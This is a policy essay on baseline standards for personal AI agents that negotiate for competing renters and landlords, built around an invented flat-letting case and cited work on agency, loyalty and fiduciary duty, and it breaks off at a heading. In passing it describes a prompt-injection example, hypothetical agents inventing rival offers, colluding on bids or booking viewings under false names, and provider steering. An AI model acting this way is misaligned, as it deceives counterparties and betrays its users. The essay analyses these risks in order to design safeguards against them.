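# Baseline standards for personal AI agents that act for competing people and groups, and who negotiates them

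## Personal AI agents, the people they act for and the people they deal with

A personal AI agent is software that takes actions, such as booking, buying or negotiating, on behalf of a particular person or group. A renter might use one to look for flats and arrange viewings, and a plumber might use one to chase unpaid invoices. Meta and OpenAI both launched one in 2026, and they have several competitors. The people these agents work for often want incompatible things. Two renters may want the same flat, or a tenant may want a lower rent and a landlord a higher one. A baseline standard would be a set of requirements that every agent must meet, whatever its user prefers. The requirements it could include depend on how the agents work and who has a stake in what they do.

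*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines AI agents as systems that can plan and execute interactions in open-ended environments. Unlike a chatbot, which deals only with its user, an agent also acts outside the conversation, for instance on a flight-booking website. An agent can also work from an instruction that leaves many details unspecified, whereas ordinary software, such as a sorting program, performs one fixed task.

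Agency in this sense comes in degrees. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025), by the computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton, describes it along seven dimensions, including planning, learning from feedback and autonomy, and allows that even a robot vacuum cleaner has a little of it. Chai and Railton also observe that a user can give an agent an end goal and some constraints and leave the means to the system, much as a passenger gives a driverless taxi a destination without specifying every turn. This delegation is most of what makes an agent useful, but it is also why the agent's conduct towards other people becomes an issue. Someone who asked for a cheap flat did not choose, and may never read, the messages that brought the rent down.

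### The parties

The person or group an agent acts for is its principal, a term from the law of agency. The principal is usually the user. When the principal is a group, such as a company, association, union or public body, the two can differ, because an employee or a committee has to instruct the agent on the group's behalf. Chai and Railton note that an organised group can consist of agents and also be capable of agency itself, which is a reason to treat the association, and not each of its members, as the principal. The members may still disagree with one another, and it may still be unclear who is responsible for mistakes. Chan and colleagues suggest that where an employee uses a company's agent, the employee, the managers who review its actions and the corporation could all bear some responsibility.

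A counterparty is the person or group on the other side of a dealing, whether or not an agent represents them. An outsider is anyone who takes no part in the dealing but is affected by it. The provider is the company that builds or runs the agent, and it may have its own interests in what the agent does.

As Chan and colleagues point out, AI agents are not legal entities, so the agent itself is not a party, and a promise or debt has to belong to someone else. They also distinguish the product from its instances. One underlying model can run for millions of people, each with an instance that has its own history, memory and tools. Two people who bargain with each other through agents may therefore be using the same product from the same company.

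### How an instruction becomes an action

Suppose a renter, Dana, asks her agent to find a two-bedroom flat near the hospital for at most £1,450 a month and to book viewings after six. The language model at the centre of the agent can only produce text. Software around the model keeps a memory of earlier exchanges and passes the model's commands to tools, which are other programs such as a calendar, a mailbox or a web browser. Anthropic's agent, Claude Duet, is a well-documented example, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026) covers the company's account of it. Duet's browser runs on a dedicated virtual machine, a simulated computer in the cloud, and the agent controls the browser with commands to open pages, click and type. Text from the pages can then reach the agent and influence its next command.

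Many of the websites Dana needs require a login. According to Anthropic, Duet has no access to her passwords. She types a password into a form inside the Claude app, which encrypts it and sends it directly to the cloud browser, and the browser enters it on the website. For connected apps, a separate service proves that the user has logged in by adding a string of characters, called a sign-in token, to each request. Keeping passwords and tokens from the model matters because a model can leak whatever it can read, and an agent reads a lot of text written by strangers. In an attack called prompt injection, someone could hide an instruction in a flat listing for any visiting agent to forward the applicant's payslips.

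An agent that signs in with Dana's password may look exactly like Dana to the letting website. Help Net Security's *Descope Envoy brings AI agent authentication to consumer apps* explains that the session then contains no record of the agent's involvement, so when an order goes wrong, the logs show only the human customer. With delegated access, the agent has its own identity and permissions, which the business can revoke without signing the customer out. The article covers the launch of a product that provides delegated access, so its warnings partly serve to promote that product, but the distinction is real. Chan and colleagues use "identity binding" to mean establishing who a person or company is and linking that identity to an agent or its actions. They stress that the identity need not be made public. For example, a trusted intermediary could hold it in case of a dispute.

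Permissions determine what the agent may do with the access it has. Duet will not get into someone else's account, trade securities or move money between bank accounts, even if the user approves. It needs approval each time it makes a payment or creates an account. When an action needs approval, the app shows a card with the proposed action, its destination and its content. A separate automated check assesses whether the action matches what the user intended. Both the card and the check are outside the model that does the task, so nothing the model reads on a web page can approve the action.

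Another program screens outgoing messages for sensitive information. Anthropic instructs Duet never to share full payment card numbers or government identification numbers, even at the user's request. Duet may share health and financial details with explicit consent, and an instruction to send them can count as consent. So Dana's agent could presumably send a landlord her payslips, but she would have to provide her passport number herself.

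How well this works depends partly on whether Dana reads the cards. Anthropic calls approval fatigue a serious issue, because "too many requests teach people to tap through them", and it concedes that the screening may miss sensitive information or flag harmless messages. It is also unclear which messages produce a card. At the launch, ETV Bharat's *Claude Duet* (2026) quoted Anthropic as saying that Duet "is designed to ask before it sends a message". A few days later, Help Net Security reported a security account in which the requirement covers potentially sensitive messages. An opening offer on a flat might or might not count as sensitive.

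### The agents on offer in late 2026

OpenAI's agents, called Dots, work on similar principles. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes agents that each have their own computer, rules that the user can set, and a separate check before an agent acts. The Indian Express' *OpenAI's Dots explained* adds that Dots can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and that a Dot without an assigned task does background research in a read-only mode, in which it cannot send messages, change anything in an app or control the browser. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Dots AI agent* reports that a Dot noticed an early tester had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice and submitted it once the tester approved. By 2 December 2026, Dots had reached ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, which advertises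 uses such as starting a refund request after the user approves it and watching for apartments that match a budget. In October, Duet was still a research preview with a waiting list for paying subscribers in the United States. Anthropic aims it at professionals and small businesses, and The Indian Express judged it less capable than its rivals at personal tasks such as booking reservations. Duet can make purchases through two digital wallets, with the user's approval for each purchase.

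Meta's Muse is the consumer product of the group. It had passed 5 million downloads by the end of September, Help Net Security reports, although some companies, including Amazon and JPMorgan Chase, have blocked it. One reporter found Muse useful for comparing products but said it sometimes makes mistakes, according to Hindustan Times. Muse is free, and Meta plans to fund it by taking a cut of transactions, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), which summarises reporting by the newsletter Platformer. Instinct, from a start-up of the same name, is an agent for personal use that works through messaging, according to the same summary. Google markets Gemini Spark as "your 24/7 personal AI agent".

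### One flat, one week

A two-bedroom flat comes up to let on a Monday. The case is invented, but it begins with something OpenAI already advertises. The landlord, Ms Hale, asks £1,400 a month but would accept as little as £1,300. Dana would pay up to £1,450, and another renter, Piotr, up to £1,500. All three have agents, and each agent has its own principal's limit but not the others'. Dana and Piotr also belong to a tenants' association, a group principal whose agent pools what members report about rents and repairs. The neighbours in the building have no agent in the negotiation and do not know it is happening.

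On Monday evening both renters' agents find the listing and request the only viewing after six on Tuesday. Piotr's agent gets it, and Dana's has to settle for Wednesday lunchtime. The renters are simply competing, and whatever one gains the other loses.

By Wednesday night both renters want the flat, and their agents start to bargain with Ms Hale's. If Dana were the only applicant, any rent between £1,300 and £1,450 a month would leave both her and Ms Hale better off than no deal. Their agents would be bargaining over how to divide a shared gain of £150. At £1,350, Dana would keep £100 of it and Ms Hale would get £50. But Piotr wants the flat too. If each renter's agent keeps bidding for as long as a deal is still worth having, Piotr gets the flat at just above £1,450, where Dana's agent has to stop. The total gain is now £200 a month, of which Ms Hale gets about £150 and Piotr about £50.

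Agents can also enlarge the gain. Ms Hale expects to pay a decorator £600 before the new tenancy starts. Piotr paints for a living and would do the work for as little as £250 off his first month's rent. Any reduction between those two sums suits both of them, so the agents have found an extra £350 for them to share. Piotr's agent then offers another £60 a month if the lease lets him rent the flat to holidaymakers while he travels. Ms Hale's agent accepts, subject to her approval. Both principals are pleased, but the neighbours are outsiders to the deal and bear part of its burden, because they will hear the holidaymakers' suitcases on the stairs.

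On Friday, before anyone has signed, the association's agent asks its members' agents what they learned that week. Dana's and Piotr's agents bid against each other on Thursday, but both share what they know. Dana's passes on the rent at which it dropped out, and Piotr's passes on the condition of the boiler. In return, both learn that a similar flat upstairs went for £1,340 in the spring, and that one of Ms Hale's tenants waited five weeks for a repair. The exchange helps both principals. Piotr's agent uses the information about the repair to ask for a repair deadline in the lease, and Dana's has a better idea of what to offer for the next flat.

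A rule for such agents therefore cannot depend on who is competing with whom, because that changes within days. A ban on any exchange between renters' agents would have stopped the one on Friday, which seems harmless and probably useful. A general instruction to cooperate would have allowed the two agents to agree on Wednesday that Dana would withdraw, and Piotr's agent could then have pushed the rent down from about £1,450 towards £1,300 at Ms Hale's expense.

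### What the agents must do, and who may decide it

Most of the safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI describe protect the principal from the agent's own mistakes or from strangers who try to hijack it. They do much less to protect anyone else. Dana could tell her agent to claim a rival offer that does not exist. Piotr could tell his to book every viewing under invented names to keep other applicants out. That would be a small version of what Chan and colleagues describe as a Sybil attack, in which one person creates many false identities to undermine a network. An approval card would prevent neither, because the person who taps "approve" is the one who wants the action taken.

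Duet refuses to enter someone else's account even when its user wants it to, and this protects people who may never have heard of Duet. But Anthropic made this rule only for its own product, and neither Ms Hale nor the neighbours can count on the next provider to do the same. What must every personal agent do, or refuse to do, regardless of who its principal is or what they want? And who may decide that: the providers, their customers, a legislature, or a body in which the landlord and the neighbours also have a say?

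## What a baseline standard is and what it leaves to the user

A baseline standard is a set of requirements that every personal agent must meet and that no principal can switch off. Customisation is whatever a principal may choose about its agent's goals, manner and methods within those requirements. Suppose the standard forbids agents to invent rival offers. Dana can still tell her agent to open at £1,300, to sound friendly or cold, to hold out until Friday and to keep quiet about her limit. But she cannot tell it to claim falsely that another landlord has offered her a flat for £1,320.

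The standard has to cover every agent because Ms Hale does not choose which one a renter uses. It can still leave many decisions to principals. If it required agents to get consent before sharing health details, Dana would decide each time whether to share hers, but she could not stop the agent from asking. The definition also doesn't specify who writes the standard or whether it is any good, so a bad list written by one company would still be a baseline standard if every other company had to follow it.

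### Defaults, protocols, usage policies and laws

Several other kinds of rules already shape what agents do. A ban on invented offers could appear in any of them, and its effect would differ in each.

A default is what an agent does until someone tells it otherwise. If honesty about rival offers were only a default, Dana's agent would tell the truth until she instructed it to bluff. The default would protect Ms Hale only from renters who never thought of lying, and they posed little danger to her anyway.

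A protocol is a shared technical format that agents and services use to identify themselves, exchange permissions and transact. It determines how Dana's agent connects to Ms Hale's, but not how either agent behaves once connected. For example, a made-up offer can still arrive in the correct format with a valid digital signature.

A usage policy sets out what a provider's customers may do with its product. If a customer breaks one of the policy's rules, the provider can close the account, and the customer can then sign up with a provider that doesn't have that rule.

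A law may apply to Dana without regulating how her agent is designed. If her invented offer amounts to fraud, a court can hold her responsible, but only if Ms Hale finds out about it. A baseline standard would require the agent to refuse as soon as Dana asks. A legislature could also write that requirement into law.

### Layers of instruction

An agent receives instructions from several sources, so its designers need a way to rank them. The best-documented ranking is the "chain of command" in OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that every policy in the Spec and every outside instruction has a level of authority, and that the model should follow the one with higher authority when two conflict.

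Suppose a relocation firm builds a flat-hunting service on an OpenAI model, and Dana uses it. The law applies to OpenAI, the firm and Dana, but it reaches the model only indirectly, because no legislature sends the model instructions. OpenAI has hard rules that neither the firm nor Dana can override, and one of them requires the model to avoid breaking the law. The others are also mostly prohibitions, and they cover contributing to catastrophic risks, causing direct physical harm and trying to undermine the chain of command.

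The firm's instructions come next. The firm might restrict the service to lettings and ask for formal English. Dana then asks for two bedrooms near the hospital for at most £1,450. The model follows all of these instructions unless they conflict. If Dana asks for help with a tax return, the firm's restriction overrides her request. If she asks the model to break into Ms Hale's mailbox to find out the lowest rent Ms Hale would accept, a hard rule overrides the request, even if the firm has approved it.

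Defaults fill the remaining gaps. The model can adjust some of them without being told to, for example by inferring a preferred tone from the way Dana writes. Others, including truthfulness and objectivity, change only on an explicit instruction. For details that nobody specified, OpenAI also gives the model considerations such as preferring reversible actions and keeping each action in proportion to the task.

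OpenAI wrote both the prohibition on helping with a bomb and the policy against abusive language, but a user's request can outrank only the second. A user who asks the model to "roast" them, for example, should generally get the roast. A rule that protects Ms Hale would therefore have to be a hard rule, which users can't override. Truthfulness is only a default. OpenAI's example of overriding it is a user who asks for a different factual stance, which concerns what the model tells its own user. A lie to a landlord might still break the hard rule on legality, but many lies in a negotiation are legal.

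OpenAI deliberately keeps the hard rules few. It argues that training models to decide which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". That is a good reason for one company not to write a long list of rules by itself, but a weaker reason against having a long list at all, since legislatures regularly make moral judgements for whole countries.

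OpenAI's Model Spec covers only that company's models, so it is not a baseline standard. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* announced that the text was in the public domain, so a competitor may adopt it but may also delete the parts it dislikes. OpenAI's own models do not always meet it either. The company usually writes the document to describe behaviour it expects up to three months ahead, and it concedes that training can miss cases or teach the wrong thing.

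Anthropic's rules for Duet are similar in that the user's approval is enough for a purchase but not for getting into someone else's account.

### Krier's nested layers

Seb Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* uses layers to answer the broader question of whom an agent should be loyal to. Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, compares the layers to Russian dolls. The outermost layer is the law, which stops anyone from using an agent for fraud or violence. Inside it is the market, where model providers and the businesses that deploy their models set terms that customers accept or reject. At the centre is the individual, whose agent should be a tireless advocate within the limits set by the other two layers.

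OpenAI ranks the provider above the deploying business, but Krier puts both in one layer because he sees both as voluntary associations. A user who finds one provider's agent too restrictive can switch to another. He expects agents to be loyal and useful mainly because of this competition, while the state enforces contracts and forbids actions too dangerous for anyone to bargain over.

Competition may well do that for Dana, since she can leave. Ms Hale and the neighbours cannot, because they are not customers of Dana's provider. A provider could even win renters by offering an agent that bluffs well. In Krier's scheme, then, everyone except the user depends almost entirely on the outermost doll for protection. He says an agent should not be a tool for crime, just as a word processor does not excuse its owner for writing a fraudulent cheque. The comparison works for the owner's liability,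 but a word processor still types the cheque, and a baseline standard is for people who want the agent to refuse.

Krier recognizes that the law has to do more than forbid crimes. Before anyone can bargain about noise, someone must decide whether people start with a right to make it or a right to quiet, and that decision affects who ends up richer. He would start with the rights courts have already established and leave changes to democratic politics.

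### A floor under many creeds

*Personalized Constitutionally-Aligned Agentic Superego* (Watson, Amer and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that shows how software could combine a fixed minimum with extensive customisation. The prototype is a separate program that checks an agent's plan before the agent carries it out. Users choose from a library of rule sets, such as one for vegans and one for Jewish dietary law, and set how strictly each applies, from 1 (a gentle suggestion) to 5 (an absolute mandate). The program can then allow the planned action, block it, propose a change or ask the user. A "universal ethical floor" sits beneath all the rule sets, and no setting affects it.

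In tests of their own product, Watson and colleagues found that it cut one measure of harmful output by up to 98.3%. With Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, it refused every request in a set of harmful tasks for agents. However, refusing a plainly harmful request is easier than noticing that a polite email to a landlord contains a lie. The design separates the choice of a user's personal rules from the choice of what the floor contains. A vegan's agent can apply vegan rules at level 5 to the vegan's own shopping, and the seller loses at most a sale. The contents of the floor affect everybody, and here they draw on an initiative in which some of the system's designers take part.

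### What the list might contain

A useful way to sort the possible provisions is by whom they mainly protect.

| Who benefits most | Candidate provisions |
|---|---|
| The principal | Get approval before any payment or binding promise. Disclose any interest the provider has in the deal. Keep the principal's limit confidential. |
| The counterparty | Tell no lies about facts that bear on the deal. Make no threats. Keep agreements. Do not fix bids with rival bidders. |
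| Outsiders | Notify people whom a deal will foreseeably burden. Do not pass on personal information about people outside the deal. |
| The shared system | Use one identity per principal. Release bookings that the principal no longer needs. Keep records that allow attribution, so that an investigator can trace an action to the agent, its provider and its principal. |

Providers already offer some of what the first row requires, because customers want it. The row also includes part of the duty of loyalty, which is the obligation to act in the principal's interest within the task and without undisclosed conflicts. Under the other rows, a principal accepts limits for somebody else's benefit, and customers are less likely to demand such limits.

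Some provisions help more than one group. A rule against booking viewings under invented names, for example, would stop Piotr's agent from shutting out other applicants, misleading Ms Hale and making the booking system less useful to everyone. Provisions can also be in tension. If Ms Hale's agent asks Dana's for the highest rent she would pay, Dana's agent can't give the true figure without breaching confidentiality or make one up without being dishonest, so it has to decline. Declining protects Dana only if agents normally decline such questions. If honest agents answered whenever their principals had little to spend, Ms Hale could infer from a refusal that Dana had more.

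### Four prohibitions and an argument for them

Chai and Railton propose a much shorter list. They look for principles that are widely accepted within and across cultures and well grounded in human experience. Their examples restrict unilateral harm, coercion, deception and the violation of agreements, and favour cooperation, reciprocity, respect for basic rights and the protection of vital resources.

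The restrictions are easier to turn into requirements than the aim of favouring cooperation. An agent can avoid deceiving anyone it deals with, but if it must favour cooperation, it needs to know with whom. If Dana's agent cooperates with Piotr's to hold down the rent, for example, it is not really cooperating with Ms Hale.

Chai and Railton think AI agents could be subject to principles of this kind on the same terms as corporations. The law already holds companies to similar standards, although a company has no unified mind or moral emotions. It is enough that a company pursues goals, can follow or break norms, and responds to penalties and rewards.

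Their main argument comes from social contract theory, the tradition in philosophy that justifies rules by the benefits of mutual restraint. It concerns the interests of AI agents themselves, and its steps are roughly these:

1. An AI agent pursues its goals among other agents, human and artificial, whose goals may conflict with its own.
2. Whatever those goals are, it needs some freedom, security and resources to pursue them.
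3. Coercion, domination, manipulation and deception put these at risk. An AI system powerful enough to dominate the rest would threaten other AI agents as well as people.
4. Mutual restraint and cooperation, where feasible, reduce the risk and leave nearly everyone better off than they would be apart.
5. AI agents therefore have essentially the same reasons as humans to regulate themselves by shared norms and to protect those norms.

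In support, Chai and Railton cite research in which AI agents learned to cooperate, divide labour and manage common resources without pre-programmed norms.

The first two steps don't fit personal agents well because, as Chai and Railton say, people mostly specify the goals of today's agents from outside. Dana's agent is looking for a flat near the hospital only because Dana wants one. The argument works better when applied to the principals instead of their agents. Dana, Piotr and Ms Hale all want to get on with their lives, and all stand to lose from lies, threats and broken promises. They could each accept some limits on their own agent in return for the same limits on everyone else's.

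The fourth step is then the weak one. A company with 5,000 flats to let deals with renters every day but never rents a flat itself. It might gain more by pressuring renters than it would lose if they could pressure it back. The neighbours have no agent in the negotiation and nothing to offer in return for restraint, so those bargaining for mutual advantage have little reason to include them.

One reply is that people change roles. Piotr, who wants to let to holidaymakers this year, may live below someone else's holiday let next year. I think this applies to many of the people in the building, but not to the company with 5,000 flats. The list needs support from basic rights if it is to bind the company or protect someone who will never have any bargaining power. Chai and Railton include respect for basic rights among the things to favour, but mutual advantage alone does not establish it.

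### Different cultures, one list

People disagree about values, partly along cultural lines. It therefore seems that a common list of standards vague enough for everyone to accept would require nothing in particular, while a specific one would impose some people's values on others.

Research that Chai and Railton describe suggests the dilemma is real. A group of ethnographers, economists and others studied fifteen small-scale societies and found that all of them had ideas of fair division and people willing to give something up to enforce them. But their ideas of fairness differed, and societies that made their living more collectively tended to have more egalitarian ones. All fifteen could approve a rule that agents must "divide gains fairly", but Dana's agent couldn't work out from that rule how much of the £150 she should get. A rule requiring an equal split would settle her share, but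 some of the fifteen would presumably object to it.

*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), a paper whose contributors include staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, looks for common ground in values that recur across many cultures, such as bodily and psychological safety, the ability to form relationships, and the ability to exercise agency. It concedes that not everybody accepts even these values, and that people who do may interpret them differently. It concludes that when values are fundamentally opposed, designing an AI system unavoidably means choosing between them.

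Chai and Railton are more optimistic. They point out that medicine, public health and industrial safety also involve competing interests and disagreements about values, yet people have developed national and international standards in each of these fields. The remaining disputes stand out partly because so much around them is settled. They accept that wide agreement does not prove a principle correct, since minority views have often turned out to be right. But they see no real way to create a workable standard without relying heavily on shared values while leaving room for other values.

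The dilemma is more serious for rules about outcomes, such as what rent is fair, than for rules about methods. Two people who disagree about how much a landlord deserves can both object to an invented offer, because either of them could be deceived by one. But even methods have local meanings. "That's my final offer" is a promise in some places and an invitation to keep bargaining in others. So I doubt that a list of rules can avoid imposing anything. It can impose less by ruling out certain ways of getting a deal and leaving the terms to the parties. Someone will still object to those rules, so it matters who had a say in them.

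### Rules that cannot foresee the case

Another objection to a fixed list is that its author can't anticipate everything an agent will meet, and the same words or actions can mean different things in different places, as the trouble with "final offer" suggests. Chai and Railton conclude that no set of fixed guardrails would be enough. Applying a principle takes an understanding of the situation, which they believe agents have to acquire through practice, much as children do.

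They point to recent proposals to give agents "normative competence", the ability to reason about a society's changing norms and adapt to them. An agent would notice signs of disapproval, work out which action had caused them, and adjust. It would also need somewhere to look up answers, so a letting association, for example, could publish its rules with worked examples and run a service for doubtful cases. Ms Hale's agent could ask the service whether it may reject an applicant over an unpaid bill that the applicant disputes. A panel of people would decide some cases, and software that predicts the panel's verdicts would answer the rest quickly enough for a negotiation.

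An agent that had learned local custom would know when a landlord is likely to take "final offer" literally, and so when using the phrase would deceive her. Letting local norms replace the fixed list is riskier. In a town where landlords quietly avoid applicants with foreign names, an agent that learned from what people tolerate would learn to avoid them too. An agent also cannot learn from disapproval that never reaches it. The neighbours do not know that anyone is negotiating about holiday lets, so they cannot object in time. And an agent that discovers a rule only by breaking it will wrong someone before it learns.

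Avoiding punishment is also different from following a norm. An agent that is excellent at predicting disapproval will know when nobody is going to find out about a violation, so supporters of normative competence also want agents to follow norms when breaking them would go unpunished. This is very close to what a baseline standard is supposed to secure.

OpenAI defends written rules for other reasons. A more intelligent model may get better at working out what a set of values implies, but intelligence alone does not determine how to trade one value against another. If the only rule were to "be helpful and safe", the model would make all the decisions and people would have no text to dispute or revise. A model also rarely knows a user's whole situation, so specific guidance makes its behaviour more predictable. OpenAI compares the Model Spec to a constitution that needs something like case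 law for unforeseen cases, and accepts that explicit rules will never capture everything that matters.

The two approaches are compatible if the prohibition on deception applies everywhere and an agent uses its knowledge of local custom only to judge whether a particular sentence deceives. The agent would then still be bound by the prohibition in places where fraud is tolerated.

### The flat again, under a short list and a long one

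Suppose the short list consists of Chai and Railton's four restrictions, and the long list adds everything in the table. The two lists give the same results for much of Dana's and Piotr's week. Both forbid the invented rival offer and the viewings under false names. Both let Piotr outbid Dana, because losing an auction disappoints her but doesn't wrong her. Both let him paint the flat in return for a lower first month's rent.

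The two lists differ first on bookings. Suppose Piotr's agent books evening viewings at twelve flats in his real name, and he then decides he cares about only two. The agent has not lied, threatened anyone or broken a promise, and it is debatable whether a wasted slot counts as harm. The short list probably allows it to keep all twelve bookings, while the long list requires it to release the other ten, which might let Dana see one of those flats after work.

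The lists differ more on the holiday lets. Under the short list, the answer depends on whether noisy guests are a unilateral harm to the neighbours, which depends on what the neighbours are entitled to. If the building's leases guarantee quiet, Piotr's agent should not agree to the clause. If they don't, the list gives the agent little guidance, and Krier's question about who starts with which right remains open. The long list requires the agent to notify the neighbours before anyone signs, so they could object or ask for a limit on the number of nights.

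Giving notice delays the deal, however. While the neighbours are thinking it over, Ms Hale goes without a tenant and Piotr may lose the flat to someone who doesn't want such a clause. The rule also needs a limit on who gets notice. "People whom a deal will foreseeably burden" covers both the family downstairs, who clearly should be told, and the hotel across the road, which may lose a few guests but probably should not be told.

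The short list works worst if Dana's agent agrees to withdraw so that Piotr's can push the rent down. Ms Hale could lose up to £150 a month, or £1,800 over a year. But nobody has coerced her, and Dana is free to stop bidding. Unless one of the agents lies about why Dana dropped out, it is also hard to say that anyone deceived her. The result is arguably a harm, but two parties caused it together, and neither would have harmed her just by declining to bid. The long list forbids the agreement outright.

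The long list also causes problems on Friday. The tenant who waited five weeks for a repair is not a party to Piotr's deal, so the rule on personal information might stop the association's agent from passing on the story that helped Piotr. Even with the name removed, people may be able to identify the tenant in a building with six flats. If the drafters had gone slightly further and banned rival bidders from sharing any information about bids, Dana could not have told the association where she dropped out.

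These results support a short list of rules for all agents, with additions for particular kinds of dealing. Chai and Railton note that agents can act in virtually any domain, so common principles have to be far more general than the standards of medicine or education. Rules on releasing viewings and notifying neighbours belong in the additions for lettings, where people who know the business can set sensible limits. The ban on fixing bids is harder to leave to each trade, because agents could also fix bids on used cars or building contracts. There is a good case for putting it on the short list, if someone can word it narrowly enough to still allow Friday's exchange.

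## Loyalty to the user and duties to everyone else

A ban on invented offers limits what Dana's agent may do for her. But she also needs to know that the agent is working for her, not for its provider or a landlord who pays for recommendations.

The duty of loyalty is meant to secure this. *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), compares it to a doctor's duty to put a patient's welfare before personal gain and a lawyer's duty to put the client first. In law, anyone who owes such a duty is called a fiduciary. The agent's duty covers only the delegated task, which keeps it manageable. Dana's agent has to look for a flat in her interest, but it doesn't have to supervise the rest of her spending.

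### Commissions, advertising and marketplaces

Suppose Dana's agent is free, and its provider charges landlords 5% of the first year's rent, much as Meta plans to fund Muse by taking a cut of transactions. The provider earns £810 if Dana pays £1,350 a month and £870 if she pays £1,450. The higher rent costs Dana £1,200 over the year and brings the provider only £60, but that still gives the provider a reason to prefer it. The conflict is worse if one large landlord pays a £300 referral fee and Ms Hale pays nothing. The agent could then leave Ms Hale's flat off the list, and Dana would never find out. Advertising creates the same problem when landlords pay for a higher place on the list.

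A provider may also run the marketplace where its agent shops. In April 2025 Amazon introduced Buy for Me, an agent that buys products from other companies' websites without the shopper leaving the Amazon app. In May 2026 Amazon moved these functions into Alexa for Shopping, which draws on a shopper's purchase history, preferences and audio data. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that Amazon benefits from keeping shoppers in its app, collects data even on purchases from competitors, and could steer recommendations towards its advertisers. This shows that Amazon has a motive and an opportunity to steer shoppers, but not that it has done so. Shoppers would struggle to detect steering because Amazon doesn't tell them how the agent weighs Amazon's products against others.

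*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) distinguishes a representative, who acts for one party as a lawyer does, from a go-between, who deals with both sides as a matchmaker does. It describes today's large platforms as go-betweens that serve themselves and control what the two sides can do. For example, eBay detects and blocks users' attempts to exchange contact details. A "platform agent", the paper's term for an agent from such a company, would have the same incentives and know its user far better.

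Relying on a platform's agent could also weaken some of the ways people protect themselves now. A guest who liked an Airbnb can arrange the next visit directly with the owner, and a shopper can compare products on her own, but someone who leaves the whole search to the agent does neither.

### Providers as fiduciaries

The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is to disclose it. Genasci Smith and colleagues consider disclosure useful but insufficient, because it helps only people who have the time and skill to evaluate it and an alternative to turn to. Agents make disclosure even less useful. If Dana's agent presents three flats, she can learn from a note that one landlord pays a commission, but she won't see the cheaper flat the agent left out.

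They therefore propose a duty that governs what the agent does, and they place it on the companies that develop and deploy agents. Software cannot bear the duty itself, because the law treats it as an instrument of the person using it and it has no assets to pay damages. Courts are also unlikely to decide that Dana's provider already owes her this duty under the ordinary law of agency, which requires the principal to have direct control over the agent's actions. A legislature or regulator would have to create the duty. It would include at least four obligations:

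1. Disclose referral fees, revenue sharing and other commercial relationships that could influence the agent.
2. Do not steer users towards the provider's own products or partners in ways that materially undermine the users' interests, for instance by booking an affiliated hotel when a cheaper one has better reviews.
3. Use data from the task only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to another use.
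4. Get the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions, such as those in financial services.

The data obligation applies even when the user loses nothing. A lawyer who trades shares on information from a client breaches the duty of loyalty even if the client loses nothing. By the same reasoning, unless Dana had agreed, her provider could not study her negotiation and sell landlords an estimate of what renters near the hospital will pay, even if she got the flat she wanted.

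The idea that AI agents owe their users fiduciary duties has some support among legal scholars. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants overwhelmingly agreed that AI chatbots meet every condition that traditionally justifies such duties. The case is even stronger for an agent that spends its user's money.

### Agents under the user's control

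Kapoor and colleagues would give the user control of the agent. Their "agent advocate" would act only for its user, and would run on her own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud where she can see what it does with her data. Dana's advocate could search several letting sites without showing her their advertisements. It could also contact Ms Hale's agent directly, so Dana and Ms Hale would depend less on a platform that profits from being their intermediary.

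They think this requires capable AI models that anyone can download and run, because a small company that builds on OpenAI's or Anthropic's models could be harmed if either company changes its strategy. It also requires rules to stop platforms from shutting such agents out, and credentials that show who is answerable for an agent and whether it owes its user a fiduciary duty.

Few people would build their own advocate, so Kapoor and colleagues expect small companies to do it for them. They concede that these companies would be subject to the same profit motive that produces platform agents. A start-up could attract users with a loyal agent, then begin taking commissions once they depended on it. A company's advocate therefore still needs something like the duty that Genasci Smith and colleagues propose. Users who control their agent can notice breaches more easily, and if they can switch,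 the provider risks losing them.

### What loyalty would cost and how far it would reach

Someone has to pay for a loyal agent. Kapoor and colleagues accept that platform agents may be more convenient than advocates, and that hundreds of millions of people already use platforms' chatbots even though alternatives exist. If a duty of loyalty meant that companies stopped offering agents for free, Dana might have to pay for a subscription or go without an agent.

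But none of the four obligations bans commissions. A provider that disclosed its commissions and charged every landlord the same fixed fee would gain nothing by steering Dana to a particular flat or a higher rent, though it might still prefer a quick deal to a long search. Genasci Smith and colleagues want to start with healthcare and finance, where companies already owe fiduciary duties and have learned to balance them against their duties to shareholders. That would limit the burden but leave out flat-hunting, so a standard for every personal agent would have to cover more than they first propose.

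Another worry is that "the user's best interests" could mean almost anything. Dana's interests include a low rent, a short walk to work and a quiet bedroom, and she may not know how she ranks them. The proposed duty covers only what she has delegated. It follows an American pension law under which a company is a fiduciary only "to the extent" that it performs certain functions. This settles when the duty applies but leaves open some questions about what it requires. If Dana tells her agent to offer £1,450 at once, a loyal agent might warn her that she could probably pay less, but she is entitled to have the offer made.

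It is harder to see how one provider can be loyal to both sides of a deal, as when Dana and Ms Hale use the same company's agents but want opposite things from the rent. The best solution is to keep their instances separate. The obligation on data would prevent the provider from passing Dana's limit to Ms Hale's instance, just as a lawyer may not use one client's information to benefit another. Each instance could then represent only its own user. A single system that knew both limits and proposed £1,375 would be a mediator, and Dana and Ms Hale might accept that if they both knew it.

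But separation does not remove the provider's own interest. A provider that earns a commission only when a deal closes gains by making both agents quick to settle. Neither principal could easily detect this from her own agent's behaviour.

### Whatever the principal may do

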